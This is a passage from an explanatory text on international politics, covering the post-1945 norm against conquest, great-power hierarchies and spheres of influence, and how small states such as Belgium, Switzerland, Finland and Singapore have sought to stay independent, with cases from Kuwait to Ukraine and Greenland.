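The great powers also promised in 1856 to respect the territory of the Ottoman Empire, but Europeans did not regard it as fully "civilised" and kept taking its land. Goettlich therefore expects states to change how they apply the modern rule, and thinks this is more likely than the rule disappearing completely.

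In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book *How States Die*, Lemke tests whether states became safer after 1945 in the developing world, where most weak states are. He finds that deaths fell only among what he calls territorial contenders, which control land but lack international recognition. They did not fall among recognised states, which the norm is supposed to protect. The drop that earlier studies found depends on including the developed world.

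One reading of Lemke's result is that the real change happened in Europe, where American and Soviet forces held the borders in place. But the state deaths he counts include collapses and takeovers from within, which the norm against conquest does not forbid. Few Asian or African states were recognized before 1945, so there is also little to compare later ones with. His result weakens the claim that the norm kept poor, weak states alive, but it doesn't refute the norm itself.

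The rule against conquest can also work against a weak group that has no recognised state. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took about a day to overrun Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run territory inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. More than 100,000 Armenians fled. The rule did not protect them because no government had recognised the territory as a state.

### Kuwait, 1990–91

The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the best example of enforcement. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and Kuwait had fewer than 20,000 soldiers. Iraqi troops took the country within two days in August 1990, and Iraq then announced that it had annexed Kuwait. The Security Council declared the annexation void, imposed sanctions and in November authorised force. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out in February 1991, after a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. Kuwait regained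 its territory and government, although Iraqi forces had killed many Kuwaitis and set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq formally accepted the border in 1994.

Kuwait had more than a legal claim in its favour. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and after the invasion Iraq's army stood next to Saudi Arabia, which held more. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to shield it. By contrast, when Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Security Council told it to withdraw but authorised no force, and the United States went on supplying Indonesia with arms. East Timor became independent only in 2002, after an occupation that killed at least 100,000 people.

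The rule was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why only Kuwait was rescued. But it helped the coalition form, because governments that disliked American power could still agree that Iraq had to leave. Fazal thinks the rescue strengthened the rule.

### American power, nuclear weapons, trade and nationalism

Several other things changed around 1945. The United States came out of the war far stronger than its allies and wanted stable borders. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers much more dangerous. Trade gave countries access to foreign resources without conquest, and nationalism made foreign rule harder to impose.

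Scholars disagree about whether conquest still pays. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from a modern industrial society, because people must work to live and the occupier can suppress resistance. Nazi Germany took more than a third of French national income in some years. Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* that this has become harder in the richest countries. Multinational companies now spread production across borders, so a conqueror might capture a factory but lose its suppliers, research and customers. Brooks thought this protected poorer countries much less. Many weak states have little wealth beyond oil fields and farmland, which keep much of their value under occupation.

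Each of these explanations predicts restraint in different places:

| Explanation | Where conquest should be rarest | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| American power | Near states that the United States wants to protect | Most governments refused to recognise East Timor's annexation by Indonesia, an American partner |
| Nuclear weapons | Among nuclear powers and their allies | Whole-state conquest also became rare between states without them |
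| Trade and production | Among the richest countries | Whole-state conquest also became rare in poor regions |
| Nationalism | In populated land | Strong states kept invading populated countries to replace their governments |
| The norm | Wherever a border has recognition | Small seizures continued |

The evidence on nationalism is the most informative. If strong states had only wanted to avoid ruling hostile people, they should have stopped invading populated countries altogether. Instead, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Each installed a new government and left the border almost unchanged. This suggests that annexation itself had more drawbacks than before. Working through a friendly local government may also be easier than ruling directly.

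A better test would compare territories that face the same strong neighbour but differ in recognition. India absorbed Sikkim, a protectorate outside the United Nations, in 1975. Neighbouring Bhutan, which was about as weak, had joined the United Nations in 1971 and has kept its independence. Their domestic politics also differed, so one pair proves little, but a few dozen such pairs could show how much recognition matters. Government archives would also help if they recorded why leaders who considered annexing land decided against it. If American power is the main explanation, seizures should increase as the United States becomes less willing to oppose them.

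### Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. It failed to take Kyiv. That September it announced that it had annexed four more regions, although it did not control all of them. It called the war a "special military operation" and justified the annexations with staged referendums, much as O'Mahoney's theory predicts. In October, the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to reject the annexations.

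The coalition sent armies to free Kuwait, but Ukraine's supporters sent weapons and imposed sanctions instead because Russia has nuclear weapons. Ukraine still legally exists as a state and governs itself, but it has lost control of about a fifth of its territory, and the war has killed a very large number of its people.

American policy has since moved towards accepting some of Russia's gains. A draft American plan in November 2025 would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes a later plan, reported in October 2026, to create a demilitarised zone in the Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions). Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get sanctions relief.

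Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Russia still wanted about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas that it had failed to capture in almost five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026). That is less than 1% of Ukraine. American negotiators proposed redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Vladimir Putin could claim all of the Donbas on paper while Ukraine kept its cities there, according to the Ukrainian outlet NV, citing The Economist. Ukraine refused. A Ukrainian source said Ukraine would never recognise Russian control of occupied land, according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). The talks ended with an agreement on a large prisoner exchange, Vivdych reports in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas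 land Ukraine controls* (2026), and American envoys planned to see Putin next.

O'Mahoney expects conquerors to stop at the land they can hold, because nobody will grant them more in a treaty. Russia has asked for more than it holds, so it evidently thinks a treaty is still possible. The American proposal also suggests that formal title matters to Putin, since moving a line between two regions would have given him no extra land.

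### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing part of Denmark with about 56,000 people. President Donald Trump has wanted to acquire it since 2019, and in his second term he threatened to seize it from Denmark, an American ally. Early in 2026 he threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the United States controlled the island, as Sutherland recounts in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (2026).

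The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September 2026. Grieshaber (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, that it reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base, set up defence areas at two named sites and add others later. No state outside NATO may have military installations on the island. Amiri and Keaten (2026) report in *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* that the terms would still apply if Greenland became independent. Trump did not answer when reporters asked whether he had ruled out acquiring the island.

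Greenland kept its borders but lost some control over its future defence policy. The norm may have helped, because it made annexation look indefensible to America's allies. Denmark's prime minister had warned that a takeover would end NATO, and other European countries held more military exercises on the island and gave it money. But the United States also had little need to annex Greenland, since a treaty could give it most of what it wanted militarily. The Charter forbids threats as well as attacks, yet the United States made threats and later got a deal that favoured it.

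### Does the rule bind the strong?

A rule binds a strong state only if that state gives up something it wants and could take. Some states have done this. In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula. The United States put heavy pressure on all three, although they were its friends, and Israel left Sinai in 1957. The states that withdrew gave up something they wanted, but a stronger state had forced them to.

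Nobody could do the same to the United States, which has recognised conquests when it suited its interests. Under Trump, it recognised Israel's claim to the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020, the latter in return for Morocco opening relations with Israel. The norm probably makes total conquest less likely and pushes strong states towards smaller seizures, puppet governments and forced agreements. It depends on other states being willing and able to punish conquest, so it does much less to restrain a state that the others cannot resist.

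Refusing recognition can preserve a conquered state's claim to independence until its conqueror weakens. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. The United States never recognised the annexation, and all three became independent again in 1991 as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Morocco, by contrast, has not weakened since it moved into Western Sahara in 1975. In October 2025 the Security Council adopted Morocco's plan as the basis for talks. Under that plan, the territory would govern itself but remain Moroccan.

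## What do weaker states give up for safety under a dominant power?

Greenland kept its borders in 2026 but gave the United States more say over its defence. Many weaker states have accepted similar limits on their autonomy, and some have asked for them. Scholars call it a hierarchy when a dominant state directs some of a weaker state's affairs and the weaker state largely complies. Hierarchies can exist under anarchy because one state can have authority over another even without a world government.

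### Self-rule in exchange for protection

In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) treats hierarchy as a bargain. The dominant state supplies order, including protection from attack and rules that make trade safer. In return, the weaker state obeys certain commands and accepts the dominant state's right to give them. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state only forbids weaker states to ally with rival great powers. In a protectorate it controls most of their security policy, and in an empire it also controls much of their economic policy.

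This bargain gives the dominant state a reason to restrain itself. If it fails to protect its subordinates or demands too much, they may stop complying unless it forces them to. That reason is weaker when force is easy to use.

Weaker states do not always enter the bargain freely. Lake notes that a dominant state can threaten to side with one neighbour in disputes, so that the others submit to get equal treatment. In the early Cold War, the United States linked its troop commitments in Europe to the rearmament of West Germany, and could threaten to rearm it alone. This helped the United States gain authority over the other members of NATO.

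The bargain may also benefit only some of the people in the weaker state. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake describes how a dominant state supports a friendly group within a weaker one, and that group then adopts the policies the dominant state prefers. In a review of the book, Fordham points out that this leaves the opposing group worse off, which helps explain why there is so much hostility to the United States in countries formally allied with it.

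### What Lake found

Lake measured American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000 in four ways, setting the highest score in 1995 to 1 on each:

| Measure | How Lake calculated it | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | American troops in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
| Alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies the United States does not share, counting the country itself as one | Nearly all of the Americas and western Europe |
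| Currency | A four-point scale from a floating currency to use of the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade | Trade with the United States as a share of the economy, minus the shares for the other four permanent members of the Security Council | Canada |

Lake combined troops and alliances into an index of security hierarchy, and currency and trade into an index of economic hierarchy. A US ally with three allies that the United States does not share would score 1/4 on the alliance measure.

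Lake (2007) found in *Escape from the State of Nature* that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of their income on defence. His later article adds that they trade more, and that the dominant state is significantly more likely to help them in a crisis with another state. It does not always help, partly because a guaranteed rescue could encourage them to take risks. Subordinates are also more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars, even when they have no immediate interest in the conflict.

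*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of an online course text, reanalyses Lake's data. A country at Panama's 1995 level of American security hierarchy would be expected to spend about 77% less of its income on defence than a country under none, though the data fit any reduction from about 40% to 90%. Countries under more security hierarchy also started fewer militarised disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year fell from as much as 8% to below 1% at the highest levels. Economic hierarchy had no clear effect on defence spending or on starting disputes.

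These results fit the idea of a bargain but do not prove it. Hierarchy is concentrated in certain regions, and Lake reports that its effects usually lose statistical significance once he controls for region. He attributes this to the difficulty of separating hierarchy from region, but a Caribbean island may spend little on its army simply because no neighbour threatens it. The measures also cannot always distinguish accepted authority from plain power. American troops, for example, remain at Guantánamo Bay although Cuba's government has demanded for decades that they leave.

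Lake also found that regions under more American hierarchy were generally more peaceful around 2000. North America and western Europe were the most peaceful, though they were also rich. The main exception was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members built most of their cooperation after American forces left Vietnam.

### Tribute to China

China's relations with its neighbours provide a much longer record of hierarchy. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a neighbouring king could ask the emperor for investiture, a formal grant of his title and a seal. The king then dated official documents by the Chinese calendar and sent envoys to bow before the emperor and present gifts as tribute. The emperor gave them presents in return, often worth more than the tribute, and let them trade.

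China ranked its neighbours and let those it favoured send tribute missions more often. Under the Ming, Korea usually sent three regular missions a year, while Vietnam was due to send one every three years and Japan one every ten. Korea and Vietnam otherwise governed themselves. Vietnam's rulers called themselves emperors at home while accepting the title of king from China.

In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. China invaded Vietnam and occupied it from 1407 to 1428, and Japan invaded Korea between 1592 and 1598. Kang thinks China's great strength only partly explains this peace. The four states also shared Confucian ideas about rank and proper conduct, so the weaker ones regarded China's position as legitimate and did not need to fight over status. China had little reason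 to conquer neighbours that already deferred to it.

The count depends on what qualifies as a war. The Manchus, who later founded the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea in 1627 and again in 1636. The Korean king had to kneel before their ruler, hand over two sons as hostages and transfer his tribute from the Ming to the Qing. In 1788 a Qing army entered Vietnam to restore a deposed king, and Vietnamese forces drove it out within months. These cases could reasonably be left out, since the Manchus did not yet rule China in 1636 and the 1788 invasion was an intervention in a civil war. Even with all three, five wars in 473 years is low by European standards.

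The Ming invasion of Vietnam shows how a claim to protect a tributary could become a reason to conquer it. A usurper had overthrown the Vietnamese dynasty that China recognised, and his forces killed a claimant whom Chinese troops were escorting home. The Ming emperor sent an army to punish the usurper, then annexed the country. A revolt that began in 1418 made the occupation too difficult to sustain, and its leader, Lê Lợi, won independence. He then resumed sending tribute, which suggests that he preferred deference to another war.

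China's protection was also uneven. China sent tens of thousands of soldiers to help Korea against Japan in the 1590s. But when Vietnam conquered most of Champa, another tributary, in 1471, China protested but sent no army.

### Shared culture or Chinese power?

China fought often on its northern and western frontiers. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston reports that the Ming fought more than one external war a year on average, many of them against Mongols. In the 1750s, the Qing destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people who ruled a large state in Central Asia. Most Dzungars died of smallpox, were killed by Qing troops, or fled.

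Kang argues that these wars support his view, because steppe peoples did not share Confucian culture and rejected China's claim to rank above them. But they also differed from Korea and Vietnam in ways that had little to do with culture. They had fast cavalry, could raid Chinese farmland, and had few cities for China to threaten in return.

The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Harmony and War* (2011) that China's use of force depended on its strength. The early Ming emperors attacked both Vietnam and the Mongols. After the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449, the Ming relied more on defence and later built long walls. Confucian culture changed much less than Chinese policy did, so it can't explain the shift. On Wang's account, Korea deferred to China mainly because it would have lost a war.

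Power alone does not explain why China stopped at deference when it could have demanded more. One explanation, from bargaining theory, is that conquering Korea would have taken great effort and gained China little that it lacked. Shared rituals may still have helped by making clear to both sides what deference required and when a demand went beyond it. Japan is weak evidence for either theory because it stopped sending tribute in the mid-sixteenth century, and the sea was a major reason for the peace afterwards.

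### Why would a victor bind itself?

In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked what states do when a great war leaves them far stronger than the rest. They can dominate the weaker states, withdraw, or set up institutions that limit what all states may do, including themselves. He argued that the United States largely chose institutions after 1945, when it helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO.

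Weaker states fear that the victor will exploit or abandon them. The victor makes both less likely by accepting rules and giving weaker states a say, and in return they agree to an order that suits its interests. The victor then spends less on forcing them to obey. It also expects its lead to shrink, and hopes the order's institutions will continue to protect its interests afterwards. Ikenberry thought democracies could make such promises more credibly, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby their governments.

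Suppose a victor could take 10 a year by coercion for ten years and then, after its decline, only 2 a year for another twenty. It would collect 140 in total. If institutions brought it 6 a year for all thirty years, it would collect 180, so it would do better to accept them. But a victor that expected to stay dominant throughout could collect 300 by coercion. Ikenberry's argument therefore depends partly on the victor expecting to decline, or on coercion using a lot of resources.

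The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 2001 that institutions do not really bind the strongest state, which follows them only while they suit it. The postwar monetary system rested on the United States' promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, and in 1971 it stopped doing so. Lake attributes the end of that system largely to American domestic politics and economics. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and in 2026 it threatened its ally Denmark over Greenland.

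Ikenberry's supporters can reply that a leader that breaks rules loses trust even when nobody can punish it, and that the United States kept most of its promises to allies for decades. However, for most of that time the United States needed those allies against the Soviet Union, so their long security does not show that the institutions themselves restrained it. The years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 are a better test. NATO survived and grew, which supports Ikenberry's argument, but keeping it required few sacrifices from the United States until Russia became a serious threat again.

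### Spheres kept by force

The Soviet Union also led an alliance and gave its members protection and trade, but it did not let them choose their own governments. On 1 November 1956 the Hungarian prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact and become neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled abroad, and the new government executed Nagy in 1958. The United States condemned the invasion but did not intervene, because it was unwilling to risk war with the Soviet Union.

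In 1968, Czechoslovakia's leaders relaxed censorship and promised a freer form of socialism. They also promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact, hoping to avoid an invasion like the one in Hungary in 1956. The Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded in August anyway, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. A weaker state could therefore obey the dominant power on every matter of foreign policy and still lose control of its domestic politics.

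The United States used force in its own sphere, too. In 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken property from an American company. A civil war from 1960 to 1996 killed about 200,000 people there. American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. On 3 January 2026, they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York.

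Lake sees some of this as enforcement that other subordinates accepted. The Organization of American States turned the Dominican operation into a joint mission under Brazilian command, although Latin American troops never exceeded 14% of the American force. The organisation also voted for sanctions against Cuba in 1964. These votes are weak evidence of consent, because governments that depended on American trade and aid had reasons to vote with the United States whatever they thought of its actions.

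### The Shenzhen meeting

Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 for the first three-way talks between their countries' leaders. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reports fears that they might divide the world into spheres of influence. Many commentators compared the meeting to the 1945 Yalta conference, where American, British and Soviet leaders negotiated the postwar order.

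Trump, Xi and Putin talked for about 90 minutes. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised to reform the United Nations, increase fuel supplies and hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. It also warned international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction and called the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that they mentioned neither Ukraine nor Taiwan, and that the American capture of Maduro is hard to reconcile with the passage on immunity.

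Sun (2026), in *Shenzhen Is Not Yalta*, lists what each power wants close to home. Russia wants recognition of the Ukrainian regions it has annexed, the United States wants to keep rivals out of Latin America, and China wants less American military pressure in East Asia. Sun doubts that they could agree on a division, because some of their aims conflict and the countries concerned would object. For example, China also wants Russia to respect Chinese interests in Central Asia. DeCamp (2026), in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*, reports that the United States has kept increasing its arms sales to Taiwan.

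In the German Marshall Fund's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen* (2026), Beniamino Irdi writes that Russian politicians promoted the comparison, but the Shenzhen meeting produced little beyond symbolism. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Perché Shenzhen non è una nuova Yalta* (2026) argues that the three men who met there are not the masters of the world, even if they would like people to think so. But in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman called the meeting "inconsequential and chilling" and warned that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

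The lack of a written agreement is only limited comfort to weak states. The historian Serhii Plokhy points out in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine should walk away from peace talks rather than legitimize capitulation* (2026) that Soviet troops already held most of eastern Europe before Yalta. Western leaders had little room to bargain, and they gave Stalin some legitimacy for an occupation already under way. Spheres of influence depend mainly on where each great power will fight and where it will let a rival act. Neither Russia nor China sent forces to protect their ally Maduro. Ukraine, by contrast, has kept Russia from imposing a sphere on most of its territory, through Western weapons and a great deal of its own fighting.

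### What each arrangement protected, and who could leave

| Arrangement | Legal existence | Intact territory | Self-rule | Safety and welfare of the people | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea and Vietnam as Chinese tributaries | Kept, except in Vietnam from 1407 to 1428 | Mostly kept, with the same exception | Mostly kept | Long periods of peace with China, broken by invasions | Vietnam ended Chinese rule by force, but both states kept paying tribute |
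| Western Europe under American leadership | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept, with limits on defence policy | High | Possible |
| Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union | Kept by the members of the Warsaw Pact | Mostly kept after 1945 | Largely lost | No wars between members apart from the Soviet-led invasions, but harsh repression | Rare before 1989 |
| Central America and the Caribbean under the United States | Kept | Mostly kept | Reduced, and at times lost | Varied widely, with coups and civil wars in some countries | Rare and costly |

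France withdrew from NATO's joint military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave the country. They left by 1967, and France remained in the alliance. The United States lost little by leaving, since it kept its bases in West Germany, which lay between France and the Soviet bloc.

Weaker states could also leave when the dominant state could not easily stop them. Albania, which left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, bordered no other member, and Yugoslavia stood in the way of a Soviet army. Cuba left the American sphere after its 1959 revolution and survived an American-backed invasion in 1961. It then relied on Soviet aid and has been under American sanctions for most of the time since.

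Most of eastern Europe could leave the Soviet bloc only after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to keep the region's communist governments in power in 1989. Every Soviet ally in the Warsaw Pact has since become part of NATO, East Germany by uniting with West Germany. Given a choice, these countries still gave another power some control over their defence in return for protection, but they chose the United States, which was distant and let its allies choose their own governments.

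## How do small states stay independent beside a great power?

A small state that does not want to join an alliance can try neutrality, Finlandization or hedging. A neutral state stays out of other countries' wars. A Finlandized state defers to a strong neighbour in foreign policy so that it can govern itself at home. A hedging state keeps ties with rival powers to avoid depending on any one of them.

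When these methods work, they make invading a small state less attractive than leaving it alone, even though it is still weaker than its neighbour.

### Neutrality

Buffer states are in danger partly because each rival fears the other will seize them first. Neutrality can reduce that fear. A neutral state promises to keep every foreign army off its land, and a good army makes the promise believable to both sides.

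Suppose an invader would gain g by taking or crossing the neutral's territory. It would lose c in fighting the neutral's army, k in trade or transport that the neutral provides, and r through the reaction of other powers. It has reason to respect neutrality only while

g < c + k + r.

A neutral government can raise c and k but has almost no control over g, which depends on where its neighbours want to fight.

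In 1914 Germany wanted to cross Belgium for a chance to defeat France quickly, a plan the National Archives in London traces to 1905. On 2 August the German government demanded passage. *German Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response* shows that Germany claimed France was about to march through Belgium and that the Belgians could not stop the French alone. If Belgium let the German army through, Germany would guarantee Belgian independence, leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium refused the next day. Giving way would have ended its neutrality, since helping Germany reach France would have made Belgium a party to the war.

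Belgium allied with France after the First World War but returned to neutrality in 1936. Butler (1978), in *Belgium Deserts its Wife*, describes what Fernand van Langenhove, the senior official in the Belgian Foreign Ministry, thought neutrality required: a strong defence, no obligations to other states, and an assurance that if one continental power invaded, Britain and the other would respond.

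Belgium achieved nearly all of this. It raised military spending by half in two years, and Britain and France promised to defend it. Germany promised to respect its territory, and repeated the promise in August 1939. By 1940 Belgium had mobilised about 600,000 soldiers, or 46% of its men aged 20 to 40, according to the Belgian government's wartime account, *Belgium and the European Conflict*. But as a neutral state, it could not let French and British troops take up positions in advance, and its army expected them to join it on its main line only on the third day of an attack. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and the Belgian army surrendered 18 days later. An alliance might have brought help sooner, but it might not have saved Belgium, because Germany defeated France as well.

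Switzerland had a smaller army and escaped invasion. Farquet (2022) argues in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* that geography and German strategy mattered far more than anything the Swiss did. The mountains made Switzerland a poor route into France, and Hitler valued it as a neutral that "covers my flank". But after France fell, German officers drafted several invasion plans, and in most of them assumed that 9 to 11.5 divisions would be enough. They stopped planning in November 1940, as Hitler's attention moved to Britain and then to the Soviet Union.

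| | Belgium, May 1940 | Switzerland, summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 600,000 | 450,000, cut to about 150,000 in July |
| Value of the land to Germany | A direct route into France | Little, once France had fallen |
| What an invader might have destroyed | Nothing that Germany needed to win | Rail tunnels that carried German coal to Italy |
| Other powers | Britain and France promised help, but it came late | Italy preferred a buffer between itself and Germany |
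| Result | Four years of occupation | No invasion |

Of the factors listed for Switzerland, the tunnels were the only one the government could use as leverage. A senior German diplomat warned his minister that the Swiss would probably blow them up if attacked. Farquet adds that the Swiss did not finish preparing the demolition until 1942, so the threat was partly a bluff. He finds almost no evidence that Swiss banks protected the country in 1940.

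The historian Schäfer, whose work Swissinfo reports, thinks the danger was greater, and that Germany would have attacked Switzerland to reach southern France if the French had kept fighting. Even so, the course of the war in France decided whether Germany attacked, and the Swiss could not influence that.

Switzerland's efforts to stay neutral in the Second World War led it to make concessions to Germany and to harm refugees. In August 1940 it agreed to stop exporting war materials to Britain, let Germany supervise its foreign trade and lent Germany 124 million francs. The Independent Commission of Experts' *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), which the Swiss government commissioned, also describes how Swiss officials asked Germany in 1938 to mark the passports of German Jews with a "J", and how Switzerland closed its borders in 1942, when it was many people's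 only hope of rescue. The commission concludes that Germany spared Switzerland mainly because of good luck and the Allies' fighting. If that is right, the concessions did little to protect the country.

The Swiss have since loosened their idea of neutrality. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions. Russia then refused to let Switzerland mediate with Ukraine, saying it was no longer neutral. Opponents of the sanctions proposed adding a stricter rule to the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's page *Neutrality Initiative*, the rule would have banned most sanctions that the United Nations had not ordered. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless an attack on Switzerland was under way or imminent.

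On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected a proposal to tighten the country's constitutional neutrality (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland would stay neutral and decide on sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026). Belgium's experience in 1940 supports the voters' position on military cooperation, because help arranged only when an attack is imminent may come too late.

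### Finlandization

West German politicians popularised the word "Finlandization" in the 1960s to warn of what might happen to their own country. Many Finns resented the word because Finland, unlike any country in the Soviet bloc, had kept its elections, courts and private businesses while living beside the Soviet Union.

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three deferred to their neighbour and signed treaties in which it promised to respect their sovereignty. But by letting in Soviet troops they gave up the means to resist further demands, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next summer.

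Finland refused similar demands for land and a base. The Soviet Union invaded in November 1939, and about 25,000 Finns and more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory in March 1940. It joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, halted a large Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944 and then made peace. It had to pay reparations and lease the Soviet Union a naval base near Helsinki, but the Soviet army never occupied the country.

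IAI's *Small states have more power than Trump and Putin think* observes that small states often take risks to make themselves too hard to subjugate. Finland did this and suffered heavy losses, and Stalin had reason to expect another hard fight if he tried to rule the country. But comparing Finland with the Baltic states does not isolate the effect of resistance, because Finland had more room to retreat, and in 1944 the Soviet Union wanted its troops for the advance on Berlin.

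In February 1948, the month communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin proposed a defence treaty to Finland and suggested modelling it on those he had just signed with Hungary and Romania. The Finnish president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, had opposed a defence alliance until that spring, according to Mannerheim.fi, a site about Finland's wartime commander. Country Studies reports that Paasikivi had made clear to the Soviets that pressure would not be enough and they would have to use force.

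The treaty of April 1948 was much narrower than the model. It applied only if Germany, or a country allied with it, attacked Finland or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. A newspaper report from that week, *Finns Conclude Ten-Year Military Pact with Russia*, adds that Finnish troops would fight only on Finnish territory and waters. The two governments would also have to agree that a threat existed, so the Soviet Union had no automatic right to send troops. It got some assurance that no enemy would reach Leningrad through Finland, which was most of what it needed from the country.

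The treaty did not bring Finland's communists to power. They lost 11 seats in the election that July, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*. Korhonen, a Finnish Foreign Ministry official, wrote 25 years later that the articles on friendship and cooperation had become more important in practice than the military ones.

The Finns still gave up some control over their domestic politics. In October 1961, shortly before a Finnish presidential election, the Soviet Union asked for military consultations under the treaty. President Urho Kekkonen's main opponent withdrew, and Kekkonen persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to postpone the talks. Kekkonen won easily and stayed in office until 1982, partly because many Finns thought only he could manage relations with Moscow.

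Editors and publishers also censored themselves. In 1974 a leading Finnish publisher declined to publish *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet prison camps, and the first Finnish edition appeared in Sweden. Self-censorship is hard to measure because it can happen without a government order. It may also go further than the neighbour would have demanded, because people avoid testing what the neighbour will tolerate.

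Finland replaced the treaty in 1992, after the Soviet collapse, and joined the European Union in 1995. It kept conscription, a large reserve, and the option of joining NATO. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO admit no more members, which would have closed that option. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine had been officially non-aligned when Russia took Crimea in 2014, so staying out of NATO had not protected it. Finnish support for membership rose from about a quarter of the public to about three-quarters within months, and Finland joined in April 2023.

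Finlandization depended on Moscow leaving Finland alone in return for deference. By 2022 the Finns no longer trusted Russia to leave them alone, and NATO membership was a better option than any they could safely have accepted in 1948.

### Hedging

In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik defined hedging as pursuing several policies with opposite effects, to offset risks when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A hedging state might sell more goods to China while training with the American navy, so that if one relationship goes badly, the other limits the damage.

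Suppose that relying entirely on one power is worth 10 to a small state if the power proves reliable, and –20 if it abandons or exploits the state. Hedging, or keeping ties with both rivals, is worth 6 in the good case and –2 in the bad one. The state then does better to hedge if the chance of the bad case is above about 18%, and to choose a side if it is lower.

Singapore lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, but the two countries have no treaty obliging them to defend each other. Singapore also trades heavily with China and holds exercises with Chinese forces. Vietnam learned the limits of alignment in 1979, when China invaded months after Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, and no Soviet troops came. Vietnam now rejects alliances and foreign bases. In September 2023 it raised relations with the United States to its highest diplomatic level, and in December it welcomed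 Xi Jinping to Hanoi.

Hedging requires at least two rival powers, because a state with only one possible partner cannot credibly threaten to turn to another. The small state's alignment must also be ambiguous enough that each rival believes pushing too hard would drive it to the other side. Neither rival can need the small state's territory so badly that it insists on a choice.

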